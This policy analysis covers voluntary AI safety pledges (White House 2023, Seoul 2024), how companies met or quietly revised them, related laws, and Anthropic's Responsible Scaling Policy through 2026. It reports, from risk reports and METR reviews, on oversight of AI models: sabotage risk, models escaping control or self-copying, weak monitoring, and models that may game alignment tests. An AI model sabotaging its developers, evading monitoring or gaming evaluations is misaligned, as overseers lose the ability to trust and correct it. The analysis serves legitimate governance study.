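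In the July version, the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4, so they did not cover a new model that only equalled GPT-4. In the September version, they applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

The text has no penalties and assigns no one to monitor compliance, so the public would learn mainly what the companies chose to publish. Some of the promises called for outside oversight of AI systems, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

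### Scoring the companies' public record

Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed how much the companies had done. Apple had joined in July 2024, bringing the number of signatories to 16. The researchers divided the eight promises into 30 smaller ones, using the original wording, and gave each company one point for every item that its own publications showed it had fulfilled. They ignored leaks and press reports, and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 363, about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

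The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The average scores for the eight promises varied even more.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
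| Red-teaming | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The best result, for labelling generated sound and images, is partly an artefact, because half the companies had no models that produced either and most of these got full marks for having nothing to label. The eight companies with such models still averaged 84 per cent, higher than for any other promise. Weight security comes last on both of the averages Wang and colleagues give for it, 17 and 23 per cent. The two figures apparently differ because Palantir is scored zero in the first and 100 per cent in the second.

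All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let a federal institute test their models. No company received the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

A company with a low score may have kept its promise without publishing evidence. Apart from the promise to publish reports, the pledges did not require companies to document their conduct publicly, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. A high score can also overstate how well a company kept its pledges, since the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even where the company's other conduct worked against the pledge. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations,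 although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some sexual exploitation.

The scores also don't measure how much the pledges changed companies' behaviour, because that depends on what each company would have done without signing. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better, in which case companies may have signed because they were already complying. The researchers recommended that companies making such pledges publish a report six months later on what they had done for each one, and whether they would have done it anyway.

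### Thresholds at Seoul

The Seoul commitments, which sixteen companies signed on 21 May 2024, were more specific. The signatories included all seven companies from the White House's first group, and Cohere and IBM from its second. The newcomers were xAI, the French company Mistral, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

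Each signatory promised that before the next summit, in France in early 2025, it would publish a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which model abilities trigger which safeguards. According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them, and explain how the company planned to keep risks below those thresholds. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

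That is a much stronger promise than any made to the White House. But each company chooses its own thresholds, tests its own models and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Suppose two companies promise not to release a model that gives intolerable help with biological weapons. One sets its threshold at helping a novice copy a known weapon, and the other at helping an expert invent a new one. A model that could help only the novice would be forbidden at the first company and allowed at the second, without either breaking its promise. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes this as a coordination problem too, because a company's precautions achieve less if its competitors offer the same dangerous ability without them.

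Companies pledged to be open about how they implemented the promises, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would share further details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They would also explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing the companies' risks and adherence to the framework.

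Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes 12 companies that had: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight of the 20 signatories as failing to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese companies.

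In September 2026, Zhu still found 12 developers with frameworks (*Silent Revision*, 2026). The eight signatories without one matter less than their number suggests, because the five American companies with the most computing power all have frameworks. But more than a year and a half after the deadline, 40 per cent of the signatories had not kept a promise that required only a document.

### What the frameworks are worth

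Publishing a framework is useful only if readers can tell from it what a company will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn partly from older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them low scores. The researchers, who work for the nonprofit SaferAI, acknowledged that this might be natural in such a new field. But they also found many promises too vague for a reader to predict a company's decisions or tell afterwards whether it had kept them. Hibbard had made the same complaint about the SIAI Guidelines.

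Under the Seoul text, companies can also change their frameworks because the science is developing, but they should be open about changes and give their reasons. Zhu followed 710 individual commitments through 12 revisions to see whether they did. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts "will" test every model, then changes "will" to "may" in the next version. Zhu counts the change as announced if the company says it has made outside testing optional, partly announced if it says only that it has updated its testing policy, and silent if it doesn't mention testing.

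Companies did not announce 30 per cent of significant changes at all, and only partly announced another 34 per cent. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to fully announce 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. xAI gave no explanation for four of its revisions, which is hard to reconcile with the commitments it signed at Seoul.

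These figures depend on many small judgements about what counts as a commitment and when a change is significant. An AI model made the first set of judgements. Zhu, who designed the coding rules and was the only person to apply them, individually reviewed about a third. However, repeated runs of the model gave similar results, and Zhu's corrections mostly moved changes out of the silent category, so they do not appear to have exaggerated the problem. Weakening a commitment may also be sensible, for instance if a test turns out to measure nothing useful, but a company would then have little reason to leave the change unannounced.

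### The pledges beside the older guidelines

The two sets of pledges differ from the guidelines of 2000 and 2001 in ways that affect what each could achieve.

| | Foresight, 2000 | Singularity Institute, 2001 | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules | Advocates of the technology, including staff of one company | Mainly one researcher | A government, with the companies' agreement | Two governments, with the companies' agreement; each company then writes its framework |
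| Did the technology exist? | No | No | Yes, though the rules were for stronger models | Yes, though the worst risks lay ahead |
| What the rules fix | Mostly the design of machines | Mostly the design of an AI's goals | Mostly procedures | Procedures |
| Cost of a breach | Proposed loss of markets, technology and insurance discounts | Disapproval | Embarrassment | Embarrassment |

The companies have more to lose than Foresight's drafters did. In 2000 nobody had a replicator to sell, so the drafters lost nothing immediately by writing a strict rule. In 2023 a company could lose customers by promising to delay a model. That may explain why the White House commitments include testing and reporting but no promise to hold a model back. The Seoul commitments include such a promise, but the companies decide when it applies.

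On the other hand, companies that agree to a rule are more likely to be able to carry it out. The 2000 rules came from people who could only hope that some future manufacturer would read them. At Seoul, governments dealt directly with the companies building the most capable models. Several of those companies already had frameworks, so the signatories knew roughly what they were agreeing to.

Because working models existed, the pledges could also address actual practice. Testers can try to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, and researchers can count how often it does. In this respect the pledges are closer to the biologists' rules of the 1970s than to the guidelines of 2000 and 2001.

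Moving from designs to procedures weakens the protection, because a test does not by itself limit what a model can do, whereas Foresight's artificial fuel would have limited even a careless builder's replicator. A company may follow the testing procedure perfectly and still release a model with a dangerous ability, either because its testers missed the ability or because the company released the model despite their findings. Of the eight White House promises, only the one about marking AI-generated sound and images clearly requires a feature in the product, and it has the highest score.

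Pledges to follow procedures suit trained networks, whose goals nobody can write directly. Officials also don't need a theory of Friendliness, which Yudkowsky thought they would get wrong, to check whether a company ran a test and published the result.

### From promise to statute

The companies intended the White House pledges to last until regulations covered "substantially the same issues", and the text calls them only a first step towards binding obligations. Some supporters of the Seoul commitments also expected regulation. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that regulation would obviously have to accompany the commitments, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said they helped to lay the foundation for it. Foresight's drafters had also hoped that their voluntary rules would lead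 to law, but they never did.

The European Union went furthest. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and additional duties on those that provide the most powerful models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet these duties. Signing is optional, but companies that do not sign must show another way that they comply with the Act. According to Zhu, signatories must maintain a safety and security framework and send each update to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. This requirement is a close legal counterpart to the Seoul promise to publish a framework.

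Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. A government that controls access to a large market can put developers who refuse its rules at a disadvantage, which Foresight wanted but had no means of arranging.

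California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that broke such promises once faced only embarrassment. As enacted in 2025, the law allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework.

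This arrangement rewards cautious wording. A company can be penalised for skipping even one outside test if it promised to have outsiders test every model, but it can skip them all if it promised only to "consider" outside testing. It can also openly weaken a promise before breaking it, as long as it publishes a justification. Zhu points out that neither the European code nor the California law requires a company to list each change to its framework. A company can therefore explain its revisions in general terms and leave readers to find the missing promises by comparing two long documents. Zhu proposes making such a list compulsory.

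Legislators adopted the form of the frameworks before anyone had shown that the frameworks prevented harm. The code and the California law both date from 2025, and Stelling and colleagues published their low scores that December. Foresight's drafters had imagined a long trial before any law, but governments could not wait that long with AI because companies were already selling it. Legislators required each developer to have a framework and left most of its contents to the developer.

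The United States as a whole has moved in the other direction. President Trump rescinded Biden's binding executive order on AI, while the voluntary pledges of 2023 remained. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish its new framework for vetting advanced models before release. Participation would be voluntary, and only selected companies would know the details. Unlike in 2023, the public would not even be able to check what the companies had agreed to.

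The White House accord of September 2026, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, partly fixes one fault of the 2023 text by calling for independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it also calls for a board-level committee to review each company's progress. Trump described the accord, which has no penalties, as "morally binding". Londono (2026) writes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that it moves towards a standard of self-regulation and is in many ways a positive step, but leaves some questions unanswered. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress cannot agree on.

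Companies also continue to make voluntary pledges in Europe alongside the law. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised mechanisms for shutting AI down (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked enforcement power. Mistral's record is a reason to doubt the pledges, because METR had listed it among the companies that signed at Seoul and never published a framework.

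### Did the older guidelines influence the pledges?

The UK government said the Seoul commitments drew on the White House pledges, an international code of conduct known as the Hiroshima code, and the agreements made at the UK's Bletchley Park summit in 2023. One paragraph of the commitments repeats all eight White House pledges in order and in nearly the same words. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, says the idea of company frameworks came from those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 was the earliest of these.

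Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text mentions Foresight, the Singularity Institute or either set of guidelines. This is only weak evidence against a link, because official pledges rarely cite their sources. A drafter could have read the older documents, or learned of their ideas from a colleague, without leaving any trace in the final wording. Drafts, letters or interviews with the drafters would be better evidence, but none has so far linked the pledges to either set of guidelines.

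The Asilomar AI principles are a possible link. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975, and the participants agreed on 23 short principles. One calls for strict controls on AI systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves, which combines Yudkowsky's fear of a hard takeoff with Drexler's fear of replicators. But the principles include no references, and the resemblance has a simpler explanation. The biologists' meeting was already famous, and Foresight's drafters had also taken it as a precedent, so the principles could resemble Foresight's guidelines even if no one who drafted them had seen those guidelines.

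A citation would be more likely in Foresight's own later work on AI. In 2017 its cofounder Christine Peterson wrote *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper on the risks of both technologies, with Allison Duettmann and Mark Miller, who had also attended the Monterey workshop. The paper thanks three more of the workshop's participants, including Reynolds, as well as Yudkowsky and Richard Mallah, who had prepared a survey of research for the Asilomar conference. It also cites a talk that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave there. So the people who could have brought the older guidelines into the new debate were in contact with each other, but the paper cites neither the Foresight Guidelines nor the SIAI Guidelines.

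Peterson and colleagues worried more about deliberate attacks with nanotechnology than about accidents, and proposed an automated monitoring system that would reveal information to people only when it detected signs of danger agreed in advance. For AI, they wanted many systems with different purposes to keep each other in check, as the branches of a government do under a constitution. They rejected the search for one perfectly designed goal, which they compared to looking for a benevolent dictator. They also wanted computers secure enough that even a very intelligent attacker could not break into them.

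They had little faith that companies would adopt such computers voluntarily. Engineers had known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but they thought a security mechanism that cost even 3 per cent more than the usual kind was very unlikely to spread. A small company could save the money and rely on attackers to choose larger targets, and by the time it became a target, it could afford to manage the problem without solving it. They compared a better approach to building codes in earthquake zones, which are laws that require owners to strengthen old buildings gradually as they renovate them. Two people who had helped to draft Foresight's request that developers regulate themselves were explaining, seventeen years later, why developers might not do so.

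If even they did not cite the Guidelines when they wrote about AI, officials in Washington and London are less likely to have used them. Shared circumstances can account for most of the similarities. Anyone who fears a technology but does not want to ban it is likely to ask developers for tests, records and restraint, and to promise stricter rules later. The Foresight Guidelines are a documented model for the SIAI Guidelines, but the evidence shows only that the pledges of 2023 and 2024 resemble the Foresight Guidelines.

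## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. It was the first frontier safety framework, and Anthropic had revised it eight times by July 2026. The best-known part of the first version was a promise to pause if safety measures fell behind the company's models. Anthropic had never had to pause under that promise when it withdrew it in February 2026.

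### How the 2023 policy worked

The Foresight Guidelines could include a rule against a particular ability because Foresight knew which one it feared. A company that trains neural networks doesn't know in advance what each new one will be able to do. At the British government's 2023 summit, Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which any new car might turn out to have a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. Anthropic therefore made its safeguards conditional, so that if a model turned out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company would need certain protections before going further.

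Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. The policy covered only catastrophes, meaning harm that a model directly caused on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe; for example, it only plays chess | None |
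| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but is too unreliable to be much help (Claude 2, in 2023) | Basic security, rules for users, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided | Security that would probably defeat thieves other than states; no release until expert testers fail to get dangerous help |
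| ASL-4 | Undefined; Anthropic promised a definition before it trained an ASL-3 model | Undefined |

Some safeguards addressed the danger of merely having the model, which might be stolen. Anthropic had to have these containment measures in place before it trained a model of that level. Safeguards against the dangers of letting people use the model could wait until release.

Testers had to measure what a model could do, including tasks it would normally refuse. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons may still be able to answer them, and someone who stole the model could probably remove the refusals for less than 1 per cent of the training cost. The threshold for self-copying was a 50 per cent success rate on a set of tasks involving skills such as acquiring resources.

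Anthropic planned to test each model whenever its "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without improvements in method, so it rises with better algorithms as well as more chips. The company would also test every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. Since a model might become dangerous between tests, Anthropic aimed for the tests to give early warning, with a sixfold safety margin.

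For example, suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, and the tests give a warning at 100 units or more. The model passes a test at 99 units. The next test, after a fourfold increase, comes at 396 units and gives a warning before the model becomes dangerous. If Anthropic tested only after every tenfold increase, the next test would come at 990 units, after the model had become dangerous.

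After a warning, Anthropic would continue training if it already had the containment measures for the next level and could activate them. Otherwise, it would stop training and investigate. If the warning was a false alarm, Anthropic would improve its tests. If the model really was close to the next level, training would not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and senior executives would consider deleting them.

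In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It could imagine loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building AI that would soon cause a global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments. It did not accept ordinary competition as a reason, and wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

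Nobody outside the company could enforce the policy, as was also true of the later Seoul frameworks. Anthropic's board could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect directors to the board. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, would report to the board and the Trust every quarter.

Anthropic credited the general idea for the policy to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, and did not credit Foresight or the Singularity Institute. It also noted that many of the ASL-2 measures overlapped with its White House pledges.

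### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic made its first large revision to the policy in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), early signs of self-copying no longer automatically triggered stricter safeguards. That trigger had been the closest thing in the policy to Foresight's ban on free-living replicators. Anthropic thought the level of ability it had chosen as the trigger did not justify ASL-3 protection, so reaching it would lead only to more testing and faster preparation.

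In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that could significantly speed up AI research. It worried that such a system might cause rapid, unpredictable advances that outpaced the company's ability to evaluate the risks. Yudkowsky had expressed a similar fear about seed AI.

Anthropic also replaced its fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was still far enough from each threshold. Hibbard had also wanted designers to bear the burden of proof, but he wanted a government inspector to judge their arguments, while Anthropic judged its own. The company extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six.

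Anthropic retained the main promise but added an exception in October 2024. If another leading developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. That month Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had predicted in 2023 might become relevant within a year or two.

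Anthropic (2026) said the policy had pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It also said the safeguards had been affordable. This account is the best evidence that the policy changed the company's behaviour, though it comes from the company itself. It suggests that a promise to hold back a model can be useful even if it never delays a launch, because engineers have to finish the safeguards first.

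*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed the chance that a deployed model would act on aims its developers did not intend and so contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report in October 2025, together with an internal review and an independent one by METR.

### February 2026: Anthropic drops the unilateral pause

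In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It put the stricter safeguards for future models in the second group and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Before (2023–2025) | After (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards lag behind a model | Pause training or delay release | Publish the risks and the reasons for continuing; delay only in certain competitive situations |
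| Can competitors' risks justify going ahead? | In 2023, only in an extreme emergency; from October 2024, possibly also if another leading developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards | Yes, but the board must approve if this argument plays a major role |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Required once Anthropic had defined them | Partly company plans, partly recommendations to the industry |
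| Goals for better safeguards | Conditions for going further | Public goals, "not hard commitments" |

Anthropic's main reason was that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

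In its announcement, Anthropic gave three more specific reasons. One was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such a study was finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but an ambiguous result could not persuade them.

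It also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate", since governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, it expected the highest levels to require protections that no company could provide alone. It cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

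Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay, which applies to "highly capable" models. In February it defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also wait if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument, and Anthropic cannot yet match their safety.

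This requires Anthropic to delay mainly when a delay would do little to weaken its competitive position. If Anthropic has a dangerous model and cannot show that it is safe, it must delay when its nearest competitor is two years behind, but not when a careless competitor is two months behind. Yudkowsky recognized in 2001 that a pause would be a luxury for a project with a long lead.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic committed to publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and grading its own progress. Every three to six months, it would also publish a Risk Report explaining why it thought the benefits of its models justified their risks. If a report covered a highly capable model and left out so much that the public could not judge the report, Anthropic would have it reviewed externally. The reviewers could have no financial interest in the company and would see a nearly complete text.

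Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026. The contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The company was therefore still changing some thresholds as its models approached them. That can be a sensible response to ambiguous tests, but it makes it harder for outsiders to determine afterwards what the company had promised.

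### What the risk reports and METR's reviews disclosed

The August report covered February to July 2026 and ran to 186 pages. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months. In February it had cited those safeguards as a success of the policy. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses another embarrassing case, in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. A company that only wanted to advertise its safety would hardly have volunteered this information, so the duty to report seems to have had some effect.

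METR had already reviewed part of the first Risk Report, and in a note on that review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make agreed revisions to the published report. METR's next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered that section of the August report and was based only on the report's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

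Their best guess, published on 20 October, was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, the case for low risk weakens as models become more capable.

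METR's next investigation, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), went deeper and dealt with the speed of research. METR spent eleven weeks on it, from August to October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

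METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's main index of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

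Readers cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. Transparency and safety do conflict here, since publishing a faster way to build AI could make the race more dangerous. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it described in general terms the important evidence it had to leave out. But the public has to take METR's word for how well that evidence supports the conclusions.

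METR's separate review of the August report's section on automated research shows why a second reader was useful. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of that section. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold at the time.

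Whether a threshold like this has been crossed depends partly on how it is defined. METR compared the current pace with that of 2024 and 2025, while in February Anthropic had used 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. The pace may have doubled relative to one period but not the other. Most of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which much research work lacks.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that the threshold for AI-accelerated progress had been met. By then the threshold covered expected as well as observed speed-ups, which let Anthropic take the cautious course of acting on its forecast without waiting for proof.

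The 2023 policy would have made this announcement much more consequential. Anthropic's early thoughts on ASL-4 included models that would greatly boost AI research, and it would have had to stop training if the containment measures for that level were not ready. Under version 3.0, the threshold called for better security, records of all critical development work and an externally reviewed report. Anthropic wrote in February that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". Because Anthropic never finished defining ASL-4, it is unclear whether the old rules would have forced a pause in November.

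### The MisAnthropic Statement

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

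*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The names on it include Nate Soares of MIRI and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Such people would not agree on what Anthropic should do instead, and the statement proposes nothing beyond rejecting the company's "reckless attempt to amass power".

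*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center's supporting charges. One charge, that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, is true. The signatories' claim that the company had "quietly weakened its safety pledges" does not fit the February revision, because Anthropic announced it, published both versions and admitted that parts of its original plan had failed. The organisers' interests are also mixed. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, was advising xAI, a competitor of Anthropic's, when he welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024.

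Anthropic had already answered the charge about pausing. In February it argued that stopping alone could leave the world less safe. Its answer to the charge about racing is weaker, because the argument for continuing rests on what competitors would do, and to those competitors Anthropic is itself one of the companies setting the pace. Brinsa notes that in September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down.

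### The policy beside the guidelines of 2000 and 2001

Foresight's artificial fuel would have limited a replicator whatever its owner did, whereas Anthropic's 2023 rules were meant to detect danger and helped only if someone responded. Their advantage was that nobody needed to know in 2023 how to make a 2026 AI safe. They also put no unnecessary burden on harmless models, while Foresight's ban would have applied to every replicator from the start.

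The policy more closely resembles Yudkowsky's 2001 work, which also tied safeguards to what an AI could do. Anthropic's test after each fourfold increase in effective compute serves a similar purpose to his improvements counter. However, CFAI is not among the sources Anthropic named. The two may have reached the idea independently, since anyone who expects a machine to become dangerous gradually is likely to think of checking it at intervals.

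Yudkowsky doubted that an inspector could ever verify an AI's agreement with its makers. Anthropic partly avoided this difficulty by testing abilities, which are easier to observe than motives. A model that helps a novice through every step of making a weapon has the ability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may have asked badly. Anthropic admitted in 2023 that nobody could establish an upper limit on what a model could do. The tests also became less informative as models improved, because once a model passes every available test, the company can learn little from them about how far beyond the threshold the model is.

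Motives mattered again once models could do damage on their own. Ability tests can support a claim that a model is unable to sabotage its developers, but not a claim that it would choose not to. For this reason, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against treating outside reviews as audits. An auditor needs an agreed standard, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may only show that training has taught a model to do well on them. Cotra still wants outsiders to check companies' claims, but thinks the evidence has to be published first.

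Anthropic's policy bound only Anthropic, just as Foresight had no way to stop the people it feared would evade its guidelines. Anthropic hoped the policy would start a "race to the top", and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and Europe. But competitors were more willing to copy the policy's form than to create conditions in which Anthropic could safely stop development.

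### Two readings of the change

On one reading, Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise in February 2026 proves that voluntary restraint gives way under competition. Anthropic made the promise when the dangerous thresholds seemed some way off, kept it while it was manageable, and withdrew it before the more demanding levels arrived, citing competition. In 2023 it had said that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own, but it partly allowed that excuse in 2024 and made it central in 2026. This can happen without any executive acting in bad faith, if a promise becomes harder to keep and the company that made it can still change it.

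On the other reading, Anthropic corrected a mistake. Pausing was meant to make a catastrophe less likely, and a pause that only lets less careful companies take the lead does not do this. Admitting this early was more honest than keeping a promise the company expected to break, or quietly defining ASL-4 so that it had already complied. Anthropic has also disclosed things in its new reports that it might never have disclosed under the old policy.

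Which reading is better depends largely on how competitors would react to a pause. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that four companies are each about to train a model without adequate safeguards, and that each model independently has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

| What happens | Risk from each remaining company | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| All four go ahead | 5% | 18.5% |
| One pauses and the others carry on as before | 5% | 14.3% |
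| One pauses and the others slow down a little | 4% | 11.5% |
| One pauses and the others become less careful | 6.6% | 18.5% |
| One pauses and the others become much less careful | 8% | 22.1% |

With these numbers, a pause is useless only if it makes each remaining company about a third more dangerous. That could happen, for example, if the company that pauses loses its customers and its best safety researchers to the others. But Anthropic offered no estimate of such effects, and Gan's economic model weakly suggests the opposite, because competitors in the model partly match one company's restraint. Anthropic's argument shows that a pause by one company would not be enough, but not that it would do no good.

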